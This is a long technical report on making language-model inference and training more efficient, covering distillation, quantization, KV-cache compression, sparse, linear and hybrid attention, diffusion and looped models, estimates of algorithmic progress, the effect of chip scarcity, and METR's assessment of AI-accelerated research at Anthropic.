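The teacher can also be the same model at higher precision. *Quantization-Aware Distillation for NVFP4 Inference Accuracy Recovery* (2026) used 16-bit models to train their 4-bit versions. The students came close to the original accuracy, even without the full original training data.

NVIDIA used more than ten specialized teacher models to train Nemotron 3 Ultra. The student model generated its own answers and the teachers guided it token by token, so it learned from the kinds of text it produces itself.

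A smaller student model needs less memory, bandwidth and arithmetic for each answer than its teacher. But a company still has to train the teacher and run it on large amounts of text, and the student can learn the teacher's mistakes.

The student model's capacity limits what distillation can transfer. Quantization gives an indirect idea of which abilities a model loses first as its capacity shrinks. At 3 bits, Qwen3-1.7B kept 70% of its performance on commonsense questions but only 39% on knowledge and 24% on reasoning. A small student may have the same weaknesses, although training a model at its final size lets it adapt in ways that rounding a trained model's weights does not.

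### Why the gains do not multiply

Epoch AI's example of Kimi K2.6 on a 72-GPU rack shows what happens when an operator combines methods. Suppose 500 users each send 8,000 tokens and get 1,000 back, the arithmetic takes 650 ms in every case, and speculative decoding cuts the data movement in decode to a third:

| Setup | Arithmetic (ms) | Data movement (ms) | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit weights | 650 | 3,726 | 1 |
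| 4-bit weights | 650 | 1,119 | 3.3 |
| 16-bit weights, speculative decoding | 650 | 1,244 | 3.0 |
| 4-bit weights, speculative decoding | 650 | 374 | 5.7 |

Together, the two methods give a speed-up of 5.7, rather than the 10 you would get by multiplying their separate gains, because arithmetic becomes the bottleneck. With both in use, faster arithmetic would increase the speed further, though it would not have helped the original setup.

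A method also saves little time if it speeds up only a small part of the work. Attention accounts for 7% of the arithmetic when Llama 3 70B reads 8,000 tokens. If time is proportional to arithmetic, making attention 1.3 times as fast shortens the total time by less than 2%. At 107,000 tokens, where attention is half of the arithmetic, the same speedup shortens it by about 12%.

Some methods interfere with each other. Speculative decoding works best when checking extra tokens doesn't require reading extra weights, but in a mixture of experts each token may need different experts. If experts were selected at random, Nemotron 3 Ultra would read about 136 per layer to check seven tokens, compared with 22 for one token. NVIDIA still measured a speed-up of 2.89 times for a single user with six guessed tokens, probably because neighboring tokens share some experts and much of the model is the same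 for every token.

Occasionally, combining techniques gains more than the product of their separate gains. At 4 bits, Llama 3.1 70B fits on one 80 GB GPU instead of two, so GPUs no longer need to exchange results in every layer. According to *Optimizing AI Inference Across the Deployment Stack*, this can help more than the quantization itself. The 4-bit version of Nemotron 3 Ultra leaves enough memory on eight H100s for the extra layers that draft tokens, while the 8-bit version would need a second server.

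## Architectures that replace or reduce attention

Ordinary attention caches a key and a value for every token and rereads the whole cache to generate each new token. Some designs store fewer bytes per token, some read only part of the cache, and others replace it with a fixed-size summary. A few experimental designs change more than attention by generating many tokens at once, running the same layers repeatedly, or continuing to learn while in use.

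### Smaller caches

Grouped-query attention (GQA) lets several heads share one set of keys and values. DeepSeek's first large model, DeepSeek-V1, had 95 layers with 8 shared sets each, so at 16 bits per number it stored:

2 × 95 × 8 × 128 × 2 bytes ≈ 389 KB per token

DeepSeek introduced multi-head latent attention (MLA) in 2024. Each layer multiplies the token's list by a matrix that shrinks it to 512 numbers, called the latent, and stores only that. Every head has its own matrix W that could turn the latent c back into a key. The chip never has to do this for the stored tokens, because it can transform the new query instead:

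q · (W c) = (Wᵀ q) · c

In each of its 61 layers, DeepSeek-V3 compresses a token's attention keys and values into 512 numbers and stores them with 64 more for the token's position, for a total of 70 KB per token.

One drawback of MLA is that all heads need the same latent, so when several GPUs split the heads, each still has to keep the whole cache. *Multi-Head Low-Rank Attention* (2026) tested a version that can be split four ways across GPUs, and its attention ran about 2.8 times as fast as MLA's during decode. On short texts, even GQA was faster than MLA, because the matrix multiplications before attention took most of the time.

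*DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes a model that combines three kinds of compression, whose savings multiply. The model makes each entry small, merges neighboring tokens into one entry, and lets several layers share entries.

| Model | Cache per token | Cache for 1 million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 2-13B | 819 KB | 819 GB |
| DeepSeek-V1 | 389 KB | 389 GB |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 70 KB | 70 GB |
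| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | about 3.6 KB | 3.6 GB |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 0.89 KB | 0.9 GB |

In the newest model, an entry has 512 numbers stored at 4 bits each and takes up 288 bytes including scale factors. The 890 bytes therefore amount to about three entries per token for all 40 layers combined. The last two rows leave out a small extra cache for the most recent tokens, which doesn't grow with the text.

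An eight-H100 server running Llama 3 70B has room for the cache of only one user with a million-token context. If DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's 552 billion main parameters take up 310 GB, the same server running that model could hold the caches of more than 300 such users.

The model also does less arithmetic in prefill. Its upper 20 layers compute their long-range keys and values from the output of layer 20, so most prompt tokens don't need to pass through them. It uses 8 billion active parameters per token in prefill and 16 billion in decode. Coding agents benefit most because they process far more input tokens than they generate.

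Before further training, the model performed about as well as DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which has three times as many parameters. DeepSeek had also improved its training data, so this comparison doesn't isolate the new attention design's effect on quality.

### Sparse attention

In a model with sparse attention, each token attends to only some of the earlier tokens. The simplest version is sliding-window attention, in which each token attends to a fixed number of the tokens just before it. This excludes anything further back, so in newer designs the model selects which earlier tokens to attend to.

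*DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) introduced a small component called the lightning indexer. It gives every earlier token s a score for the current token t:

score(t, s) = Σₕ wₕ × max(0, qₕ · kₛ)

The indexer has its own short queries q and keys k, and w weights each of its few heads. The layer keeps the 2,048 highest-scoring tokens and runs ordinary attention on them. In a text of 128,000 tokens, that is about one in 60.

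The indexer is hard to train because it either selects a token or leaves it out, so ordinary training can't compute how a slightly different score would have changed the result. *IndexCache* (2026) explains that DeepSeek first froze the rest of the model and trained the indexer to imitate the weights of full attention, then switched to sparse attention and trained everything together. This let DeepSeek add the indexer to an existing model.

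Sparse attention on its own doesn't shrink the cache, since any token might be needed later. DeepSeek's next generation of models therefore alternates two kinds of layer. One merges tokens before the indexer chooses among them, and the other merges far more tokens but reads every entry. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), at a context of a million tokens the Pro model needs 27% as much arithmetic per new token as DeepSeek-V3.2 and 10% as much cache, even though it has more active parameters.

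#### The cost of choosing

The indexer still has to score every earlier token for each new token, so its work grows with the square of the text's length. *Multi-layer Indexer* (2026) found that on long texts, most of the decode time goes to the indexer rather than to the attention it serves.

A design from the Chinese company MiniMax shows how much this matters. Lai, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *MiniMax Sparse Attention*, group tokens into blocks of 128 and let each query read 16 blocks. Their model has 64 query heads, 4 sets of keys and values, and 128 numbers per head. With index keys of the same length, the arithmetic per token and layer at about a million tokens is:

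full attention: 2 × 64 × 128 × 1,048,576 ≈ 17.2 billion

choosing blocks: 4 × 128 × 1,048,576 ≈ 0.54 billion

reading them: 4 × 64 × 128 × 2,048 ≈ 0.07 billion

This gives the 28-fold saving that Lai and colleagues report. Almost 90% of the remaining arithmetic is spent on choosing blocks. The saving can't exceed 32-fold, however long the text gets. The measured speed-ups at a million tokens were smaller, 14.2 times for prefill and 7.6 times for decode, because collecting scattered blocks is less efficient than reading memory in order.

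Developers have since reduced the computation needed to choose which parts of the text to attend to. Several models reuse one layer's selection in the layers that follow. In the upper half of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, one layer scans the whole text and picks about 16,000 candidates, and later layers search only among these. As a result, the arithmetic per new token rises by only a quarter as the text grows from 4,000 to a million tokens.

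#### What sparse attention does to quality

Lai and colleagues also ran one of the largest controlled comparisons of attention designs. They trained models with 109 billion parameters, 6 billion of them active, on 3 trillion tokens. One used full attention throughout, one used sparse attention almost from the start, and one switched from full to sparse attention after 2.6 trillion tokens.

| Test | Full | Sparse from the start | Switched later |
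|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 67.0 | 67.2 | 66.8 |
| BBH (reasoning) | 67.7 | 66.6 | 66.1 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 76.2 | 77.7 | 73.7 |
| HumanEval (coding) | 61.0 | 64.0 | 57.9 |
| RULER (finding details in 32,000 tokens) | 75.0 | 77.5 | 75.7 |

The first two models had almost identical losses throughout training. After extra training on long texts, the switched model scored 45.9 on a set of 128,000-token tasks, compared with 46.5 for full attention. Its largest drop was on ranking and using retrieved documents, from 34.6 to 32.5.

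Sparse attention therefore causes little or no loss of quality at this scale. But the quality tests stop at 128,000 tokens, while the largest speed-ups are at a million tokens. The comparison also covers only pretraining, so quality could still drop in long reasoning after reinforcement learning.

### Linear attention and state-space models

Linear attention does away with the growing cache. Without the exponential and the division that make the weights add up to one, attention's output is Σ (q · kᵢ) vᵢ. The same sum can be written as (Σ vᵢ kᵢᵀ) q, where vᵢ kᵢᵀ is a table containing every number in the value multiplied by every number in the key. The model can add up these tables as it reads and then forget the individual tokens:

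Sₜ = Sₜ₋₁ + vₜ kₜᵀ

outputₜ = Sₜ qₜ

The table S, called the state, stays the same size however long the text gets. In Moonshot's Kimi K3, it has 128 × 128 numbers per head, as codepointer explains in *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier*. An ordinary attention head with its own keys and values stores that many numbers after 64 tokens.

State-space models reach a similar formula from another direction. They come from the mathematics of systems that change over time, such as electrical circuits. Mamba, which Albert Gu and Tri Dao introduced in 2023, lets each token influence how much of the old state the model keeps. Tan, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *The Evolution of Attention in Large Language Models*, give the update for its successor, Mamba-2, which in the notation used here is:

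Sₜ = aₜ Sₜ₋₁ + vₜ kₜᵀ

The factor a lies between 0 and 1, and the model computes it from the current token. A low value clears old information, for example when a new topic begins.

Although each state depends on the one before, training can run in parallel. Two updates in a row, S → a₁S + B₁ and S → a₂S + B₂, combine into a single update of the same form:

S → a₂a₁S + (a₂B₁ + B₂)

A chip can therefore combine updates in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, and so on. This keeps the number of serial steps small, so these models face much the same theoretical limits on step-by-step computation as transformers.

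#### Why exact recall suffers

Suppose the model has stored n pairs of keys and values, with keys of length 1, and wants the value that belongs to key kⱼ. It gets:

S kⱼ = vⱼ + Σ (kᵢ · kⱼ) vᵢ, summed over all the other pairs

The second part, interference, disappears only if all the keys are at right angles to one another, and keys of 128 numbers allow only 128 such directions. With n random key-value pairs, the interference is about √(n/128) times as large as the value itself, so it is half as large with 32 pairs and equally large with 128. Ordinary attention avoids this because its exponential can give the right token thousands of times more weight than the others.

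Gated DeltaNet, now one of the most widely used forms of linear attention, reduces the problem. Before it writes a new value, it checks what the state already returns for that key and stores only the difference:

Sₜ = aₜ Sₜ₋₁ + βₜ (vₜ − aₜ Sₜ₋₁ kₜ) kₜᵀ

If the state returns 3 for a key and the new value is 5, the simple sum would then return 8, while this rule returns 5 when a and β are both 1. *Linear Attention Architectures* (2026) describes a refinement called Kimi Delta Attention (KDA), which replaces the single factor a with a separate one for each column of the state. This lets the model keep some information for a long time while quickly forgetting the rest. But a 128 × 128 state can store at most 128 unrelated pairs exactly, whatever the update rule.

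*Kaczmarz Linear Attention* (2026) tested recall by giving models lists of pairs to look up later. Mamba-2 got 99% right at a length of 256 tokens, 97% at 1,024 and 64% at 2,048. The models had trained only on lists of 256 tokens, so part of the drop may come from the unfamiliar length rather than from the model's fixed-size state filling up.

Pure recurrent language models have also stayed small. *Accelerating Long-Context Decoding in Large-Scale Hybrid LLMs Without Retraining* (2026) reports that the best-known ones have fewer than 15 billion parameters.

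### Hybrid models

A hybrid model replaces most attention layers with layers that need less compute, but keeps a few that can look up any token exactly. Tan and colleagues at Alibaba classified 58 documented model releases. None of the 6 from 2022 and 2023 were hybrids, compared with 9 of 25 from 2024 and 2025 and 17 of 27 from 2026. They chose the models by hand, so the shares are only a rough guide.

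Most of the figures below come from their list of leading open-weight models in September 2026. The figures for Kimi K3's layers come from SemiAnalysis' *Inference Dashboard / Model*, and those for Nemotron from NVIDIA.

| Model | Total parameters | Cheaper layers | Other attention layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 69 KDA | 24 latent attention |
| Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B | 2.4 trillion | 3 in 4, Gated DeltaNet | 1 in 4, GQA |
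| Qwen3.8-27B | 27 billion | 3 in 4, Gated DeltaNet | 1 in 4, GQA |
| MiMo-V2.6-Pro | 1 trillion | 60 sliding-window | 10 GQA |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 320 billion | 34 KDA | 11 sparse |
| MiniMax-M3 | 428 billion | 57 sparse | 3 full |
| Nemotron 3 Nano | 32 billion | 23 Mamba-2 | 6 GQA |
| K2-Horizon | 375 billion | none | all GQA |

All 11 models on Tan and colleagues' list can still look up individual tokens. No leading open-weight model relies on a fixed-size state alone.

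#### Controlled comparisons

In 2024, Roger Waleffe and colleagues at NVIDIA trained a transformer and a hybrid with 8 billion parameters each on the same 3.5 trillion tokens. Only 7% of the hybrid's layers used attention, and most of the rest were Mamba-2 or feed-forward layers. The hybrid averaged 2.65 points higher than the transformer on 12 standard tests. A pure Mamba-2 model did well on many of the tests but had trouble copying from its input, for example when looking up a number in a phone book.

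*Kimi Linear* (Zhang, Lin et al., 2025) compares a hybrid of Kimi Delta Attention and latent attention with a model that uses only latent attention, trained with the same recipe. The hybrid, which has 48 billion parameters with 3 billion active, scored higher on every reported task, including long-text and reinforcement learning tasks. Because only one layer in four needs a cache, it used up to 75% less cache memory. At a million tokens, it generated up to six times as many tokens per second. This is a larger speedup than the fourfold cache reduction alone would give, probably because the freed memory leaves room for more simultaneous users.

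These results come from companies testing their own designs. Researchers who want to compare many designs fairly have to work at a much smaller scale. *Rethinking the Role of Efficient Attention in Hybrid Architectures* (2026) fits scaling laws to full attention and six hybrids. But its largest models have 0.66 billion parameters, and it tests only one of the hybrids at that size.

#### Why MiniMax returned to full attention

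MiniMax's experience shows that small comparisons can miss differences between architectures. Its MiniMax-Text-01 and M1 models mixed linear and full attention, but their successor, M2, returned to full attention in every layer. M2 has 230 billion parameters, of which 9.8 billion are active, according to Raschka's *MiniMax M2 Technical Report Notes*.

Sun, who led M2's pretraining, gives the reasons in *Why Did M2 End Up as a Full Attention Model?* MiniMax's small hybrids had looked as good as full attention on the usual benchmarks, but at larger scale they were clearly worse at problems that require combining several pieces of information. The team built a test for this weakness and improved the hybrid until it passed, but couldn't tell whether the test would still predict real performance in an even larger model.

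Linear attention also caused practical problems:

- It was far more sensitive to rounding, which had already disrupted M1's reinforcement learning.
- Many linear designs were limited by memory bandwidth even in training, so they left much of the GPUs' arithmetic unused.
- Reusing the text that two requests share is harder than with an ordinary cache. A state mixes all the tokens together, so the server can go back only to points where it saved a copy.
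- Speculative decoding has a similar difficulty, because the server must restore the old state whenever it rejects a guess.

The team also tried to convert a trained model to sliding-window attention, but its performance fell noticeably as texts got longer. Sun thinks the attention heads that search the whole text form early in pretraining and that later training can hardly change them.

Sun expected these problems to be solvable, and developers have since solved some of them. Kimi, the Moonshot team behind Kimi K3, wrote software that lets servers reuse KDA states, and says that more than 90% of the input in coding work now comes from the cache. MiniMax moved away from full attention again in 2026 with M3, which uses the sparse design described above in 57 of its 60 layers. Sun helped develop that design. Sparse attention keeps every token available, so it avoids the main weakness of a fixed-size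 state.

### Diffusion language models

A diffusion language model fills in many tokens at once. The training program hides a random share of the tokens in a text, and the model learns to predict them from the tokens on both sides. To write, the model starts with a row of blanks and repeatedly fills in those it predicts with the most confidence until none are left.

Suppose it writes 32 tokens in 8 passes. The chip then reads the weights 8 times instead of 32, but each pass processes all 32 positions:

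8 × 32 = 256 token computations, instead of 32

For a single user, the extra arithmetic adds almost no time, because the arithmetic circuits would otherwise sit idle. On a busy server, eight times as much arithmetic can make the model slower than an ordinary one.

The main weakness is that the model chooses the tokens within each pass independently of one another. If both "Buenos Aires" and "Mexico City" would fit, it can write "Buenos City". More passes reduce such errors but take away the speed advantage.

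Ant Group's LLaDA 2.0, with 100 billion parameters, was the largest openly documented diffusion model at the end of 2025. Ant Group converted it from an ordinary language model. Its fastest version generated 535 tokens per second, about twice as many as comparable ordinary models.

In 2024, Shen Nie and colleagues compared how diffusion models and ordinary language models scale, using models of up to about a billion parameters. Diffusion models improved at a similar rate but needed about 16 times as much training computation to reach the same loss. They may do better when text is scarce, because each pass through a text hides different tokens and so gives the model new predictions to learn from. Mihir Prabhudesai and colleagues found in 2025 that small diffusion models could reuse the same text about 100 times with little loss of benefit, compared with about 4 times for ordinary models. Nobody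 has shown this at the scale of a frontier model.

### Looped and recursive models

A looped model passes each token through the same layers several times before generating the next token. This allows more sequential steps of computation per token without adding parameters.

ByteDance's Ouro models, released in 2025, have 1.4 and 2.6 billion parameters and run their layers four times. After training on 7.7 trillion tokens, they matched ordinary models with up to 12 billion parameters on many benchmarks. Looping helped them combine facts but not store more of them. Their scores also fell when they ran more loops than in training, so users can't simply add loops for harder questions. Jonas Geiping and colleagues tested a looped model with 3.5 billion parameters the same year, trained on 800 billion tokens.

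Looping saves memory capacity but not bandwidth, so it suits devices with little memory better than devices with slow memory. The larger Ouro model is 5.2 GB at 16 bits, far more than fits in a GPU's cache, so the chip has to read it again for each loop. Four loops read about 21 GB per token, as much as a model with 10 billion parameters.

Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau's Tiny Recursive Model (2025) has only two layers and 7 million parameters. It repeatedly updates a draft answer and a set of working notes. It solved 45% of the puzzles in ARC-AGI-1, which ask for the rule behind a few colored grids, and 8% of those in the harder ARC-AGI-2. Many large language models of the time scored lower. But the model needs separate training for each kind of puzzle and can't read or write text, so its results are only weak evidence that the idea would work in a general model.

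### Memories that learn while the model runs

Models with test-time memory keep changing some of their weights as they read. Gated DeltaNet already does a simple version of this. Suppose we treat its state S as a tiny model that should return v for the key k, and measure its error as ½‖S k − v‖². One training step of size β then gives:

S → S − β (S k − v) kᵀ

Without the forgetting factor, this is DeltaNet's update. Google's Titans, introduced around the start of 2025, replaces the table with a small neural network and trains it on each new piece of text. Surprising text produces large errors, so it changes the memory most. Tan and colleagues describe a version that runs this memory alongside sliding-window attention and learns how to mix the two results. Google tested Titans with up to 760 million parameters on texts of more than 2 million tokens.

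In late 2025, Arnuv Tandon and colleagues tested a model with 3 billion parameters that updates part of its own feed-forward layers while it reads. Up to 128,000 tokens, it benefited from longer texts as much as a model with full attention did, while Mamba-2 and Gated DeltaNet benefited less. It also read texts of 128,000 tokens 2.7 times as fast as the full-attention model. But it was much worse at finding an exact detail in a long text, and it took over three times as long to train on short texts.

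Models that change some of their weights as they process input also benefit less from batching, because the server has to store and read a separate copy of those weights for each user.

### Whether a new architecture would change the trend

Sun calls work on efficient attention "a race to save compute", because a company with unlimited compute would have little reason to give up full attention. Most of the evidence fits this view. MiniMax's sparse and full models had nearly the same loss curves, and diffusion models started out worse than ordinary ones but improved at a similar rate.

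A saving of this kind moves a model ahead by a fixed amount. In Moonshot's own scaling experiments, its KDA hybrid needed about 1.16 times less training computation than latent attention to reach the same loss. Frontier training computation grows fivefold per year, so this gain equals about five weeks of growth. Moonshot reports a gain of about 2.5 times between Kimi K2 and K3, equal to about seven months, but that includes changes to the experts, the connections between layers, the training methods and the data. An architecture would permanently speed up progress only if it improved more than existing ones with each tenfold increase in computation, and no published comparison at large scale has shown this.

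Lower costs can still lead to new abilities. A model with a cache a hundred times smaller can work through long tasks that would otherwise be too expensive, and its developer can afford more reinforcement learning on such tasks. The model can then do more for a given budget, even if its loss on short texts stays the same.

The other view is that some abilities need a different kind of model. In a discussion on the blog Astral Codex Ten, several readers argued that today's models can't keep learning after release, and that a general system able to do so would change far more than further scaling would. One of them added that such a system would be of little use if it needed hundreds of corrections to learn a task. Another expected laboratories to search seriously for a new approach only once scaling stopped working. If so, the lack of a successor so far is weak evidence that none is possible.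 Test-time memory is the closest existing design to what these readers want. It has shown promise in models of up to 3 billion parameters, about a thousandth the size of Kimi K3, but it recalls details poorly, which is a serious problem for a system meant to learn while in use.

New designs are also at a disadvantage because engineers have spent years tuning chips and software for ordinary attention. An architecture that loses a comparison today because its software is immature can win later, as sparse attention did at MiniMax.

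All these comparisons rely on models whose developers publish their designs. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google reveal little about the architecture of their best models. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models, released in 2025, alternate full attention with sliding windows, and Google's open Gemma models also mix the two. Their closed models may well be hybrids too. If a new architecture had already contributed to the faster progress since 2024, outsiders could not separate its effect from that of more computation and better training.

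## How much efficiency gains can make up for scarce hardware

Better methods let a developer reach the same level of ability with less computation. Effective compute counts that saving as if it were extra hardware:

effective compute = training computation × efficiency of the methods

Efficiency is measured relative to a reference, such as last year's methods, which include the training text as well as the algorithms. If this year's methods reach the same result with a third of the computation, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP is equivalent to 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP with last year's methods.

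Training computation is itself the product of spending and the computation each dollar buys. With Epoch AI's growth rates for computation and chips, and threefold annual progress in methods, effective compute grows 15-fold per year:

| Source of growth | Growth per year | Share of the total, on a logarithmic scale |
|---|---|---|
| Spending, including longer runs | 3.4× | about 45% |
| Chip performance per dollar | 1.5× | about 15% |
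| Methods | 3× | about 40% |

*From AGI to ASI* (2026) uses the same split but estimates total growth at 10-fold, which it calls conservative. The rate for methods is by far the least certain of the three rates.

### Measuring progress in methods

*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) fits a scaling law to hundreds of published models, in which each parameter and each token of text counts for more the later a model came out. The paper finds that the computation needed to reach a given loss halves every 8.4 months, a 2.7-fold efficiency gain per year. The 95% confidence interval is 4.5 to 14.3 months, or 6.4-fold to 1.8-fold per year.

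The fit assumes that all developers have equally good methods at any given date. But the developers with the most computation probably also have better methods, and the fit can't fully separate the effect of better methods from the effect of more computation. Anson Ho says in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* that correcting for this could make the estimated rate up to nine times slower.

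#### Gains that depend on scale

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimate that methods became about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to find out which inventions were responsible. They trained small transformers, removed one improvement at a time, and measured how much more computation the model then needed. Most improvements saved less than a factor of two. Together, the changes they tested made training 7.9 times as efficient as with an LSTM, the network most language models used before the transformer. Multiplying the separate gains would have given a larger figure, 21.7. Even with generous allowances for mixture of experts, better text and better tokenizers, the total gain at small scale stayed below a factor of 100.

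The rest of the gain appears only in larger runs. An LSTM's loss falls more slowly with computation than a transformer's does, so the transformer's advantage widens as runs grow. If the reducible loss falls as C^(−a) for the old method and C^(−b) for the new one, the saving grows as:

saving ∝ C^(b/a − 1)

Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated their curves to the scale of 2023 and estimated a total efficiency gain of 3,360-fold, or 2.1-fold per year. The switch from LSTMs to transformers contributed a factor of 352, and following the Chinchilla study's recommendation to train on more text per parameter contributed a factor of 3.7. Together, these two changes account for 88% of the total on a logarithmic scale.

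Measured progress can therefore continue for years without any new invention. Mixture-of-experts transformers gain 63% in efficiency per year over LSTMs simply because training runs keep growing, while their advantage over ordinary transformers stays constant at twofold. The 63% figure is based on computation growing 4.1-fold per year. If it only doubled each year, the formula above would give about 27%.

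This is a long extrapolation, since the largest models in the experiments had only 29 million parameters. An earlier version of the study gave a figure of more than 20,000-fold for runs of 10²³ FLOP. Recent models also show little sign of the same pattern. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) tested whether extra computation has raised benchmark scores more in later periods than in 2022–2023. All the estimated changes were positive, but none was statistically significant.

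#### Better text

Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, trained small models with the published recipe and the public text collection of each year from 2019 to 2025. Newer text made training 12 times as efficient, and newer recipes made it 3.7 times as efficient. Using the newest recipe and the newest text together increased efficiency about 15-fold, or 1.57-fold per year, which is well below the 44-fold increase expected from multiplying the two separate gains.

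Patel and Han warn against concluding that work on models hardly mattered, because much of it went into making very large training runs possible. Careful filtering probably also helps small models more than large ones, which have enough capacity to absorb mediocre text too. Most newer datasets are selected from the same web pages, so this source of progress will eventually run out unless text written by models can replace it.

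#### The range of estimates

Estimates made in 2025 and 2026 are mostly higher than the one from 2024, but they measure different things. *The Price of Progress* (2025) finds that the cost of using a model to reach a given benchmark score falls 5- to 10-fold per year, of which about threefold comes from better algorithms. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* fits trend lines to the models that reached each level of ability with the least training computation. Such models often learn from the output of larger ones, whose training computation isn't counted, so this method probably overstates how fast the frontier itself moves.

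| Estimate | What it measures | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han | small training runs, 2019–2025 | 1.6× |
| Gundlach and colleagues | pretraining at the largest scale, 2012–2023 | 2.1× |
| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues | pretraining | 2.7× |
| *The Price of Progress* | running open models | 3× |
| Epoch AI | all training, Ho's best guess | 10× (80% interval 2–50×) |
| *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress* | catching up to a level others have reached | 16–60× |

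The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) takes its range of 2- to 6-fold from a 2024 study, so it adds no new evidence. Threefold is a reasonable, fairly cautious value to use in a calculation. Ho's higher guess includes reinforcement learning and other training after pretraining, and companies publish almost no figures on that training.

### If hardware growth halved

Suppose that training computation grows fivefold per year and methods improve threefold. After three years, effective compute is 15³ ≈ 3,400 times as large as at the start. Now suppose that a shortage of chips halves the growth of computation, so that it takes twice as long to double. It then grows √5 ≈ 2.2-fold per year, and the same level takes:

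3 × ln(15) ÷ ln(2.2 × 3) ≈ 4.3 years

The delay is about 15 months. After three years, the developer has 300 times its original effective compute instead of 3,400 times. To avoid any delay, methods would have to improve 6.7-fold per year instead of threefold.

A slowdown in chip design alone would matter much less. If performance per dollar grew half as fast but spending growth didn't slow, the delay would be only about three months, or about six if chips stopped improving altogether. But spending can't make up for a physical shortage, because more money mostly raises the price of the same chips.

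All these delays are calculated on the assumption that methods keep improving at the same rate with fewer chips. The next table drops that assumption. In the middle column, half of the progress in methods depends on computation and slows down with it, and in the last column all of it does.

| Methods improve per year | Delay if independent of computation | Delay if half depends on it | Delay if all depends on it |
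|---|---|---|---|
| 2× | 19 months | 27 months | 36 months |
| 3× | 15 months | 24 months | 36 months |
| 10× | 9 months | 20 months | 36 months |

If progress in methods depends entirely on hardware, both move at half speed, and faster progress in methods does not offset the slowdown. How much scarce hardware slows AI therefore depends at least as much on how strongly progress in methods relies on hardware as on how fast methods improve.

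### Why better methods also need chips

Small tests of new ideas can mislead researchers. Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5, said that many innovations "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale", according to Epoch AI. MiniMax had this experience with its hybrid models. Small tests can also understate an idea's value. For example, the transformer has only a modest advantage over LSTMs in tiny models. A developer without enough chips for large tests may therefore adopt bad ideas and miss good ones.

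Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, build a model in which experiments are the only thing that limits progress in methods. With A for the efficiency of methods and E for the computation used in experiments, the growth rate of A is proportional to:

E^λ ÷ A^β

λ sets how much additional experiments help, and β sets how quickly new ideas become harder to find. Growth stays steady only if E^λ rises as fast as A^β, so in the long run methods improve at λ/β times the growth rate of experiment computation, with both rates measured on a logarithmic scale. Halving the growth rate of all computation therefore halves the growth rate of ability, as in the last column of the table.

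Whitfill and colleagues applied this to OpenAI's spending projections, in which growth slows from about 2028. They measured AI's ability by how long people need to do the software tasks it can complete. AI that succeeds at half of month-long tasks would arrive in 2033 instead of 2029. For an 80% success rate, the delay would be seven years.

They also checked part of the model against data. Within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, whose members share the same methods, task length rose fairly steadily with training computation. But this did not test the assumption that produces the long delays, which is that experiments are what limits new methods.

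Recent progress fits the model poorly. The model is based on the observation that the length of tasks AI models could complete had doubled every seven months since 2019, while computation also grew at a constant rate. The forum post *METR Time Horizons* reports that the doubling time fell to about three and a half months for models from 2024 and 2025. Ho notes that abilities improved over roughly the same period without much growth in training computation. The task-length measure covers only coding tasks, on which companies have concentrated, but progress should not have sped up in this way if ability were strictly proportional to computation.

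Researchers' work may be able to partly replace experiments. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) estimated how easily, using two models. In the first, labor and computation are good substitutes for each other, but in the second, which accounts for the rising cost of experiments at frontier scale, they are hardly substitutes at all. There isn't yet enough data to tell which model is right.

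*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) adds that AI systems doing research also need chips. A company short of hardware has to divide what it has between training, experiments, AI researchers and customers.

### AI-assisted research at Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) provides the best evidence that methods can improve faster without a matching increase in chips. From August 12 to October 29, METR staff reviewed internal data at Anthropic and held about fifteen interviews. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised if the true multiple were near 1.3 or 3.

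The published part of the case rests on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarizes the results:

- Since October 2025, scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.
- Other reasonable choices in the analysis give anything from 1.1 to 2.9.
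- Including models from all developers lowers the figure to 1.4. Anthropic's earlier models may have scored too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than those of its competitors.

*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident the acceleration is not explained by faster growth in training computation. METR guesses that AI assistance accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, although other factors probably mattered more in late 2025.

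Outsiders can't check much of this. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and described the cuts as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers." According to Mowshowitz, the cuts include METR's analysis of bottlenecks, which would be the most useful part for judging the effect of scarce hardware. METR also lacked unrestricted access to unreleased models, and most of the tasks had clear answers. The acceleration is reasonably well supported, but the 80% share is an informed guess by people who saw more evidence than they could publish.

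#### How much work replaces how many chips

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works out what a doubled pace would require. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted evidence. If training computation grows no faster than before, methods have to supply the whole acceleration, so they must improve perhaps two to three times as fast. Cotra then assumes that labor and experiments matter equally:

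rate of discovery ∝ √(labor × experiment computation)

With the same chips, doubling the rate of efficiency gains takes four times the labor, and tripling it takes nine times. Ideas also get harder to find, so Cotra puts the necessary increase in labor at roughly tenfold. Anthropic's staff informally report about a twelvefold increase in productivity, though people often misjudge their own productivity.

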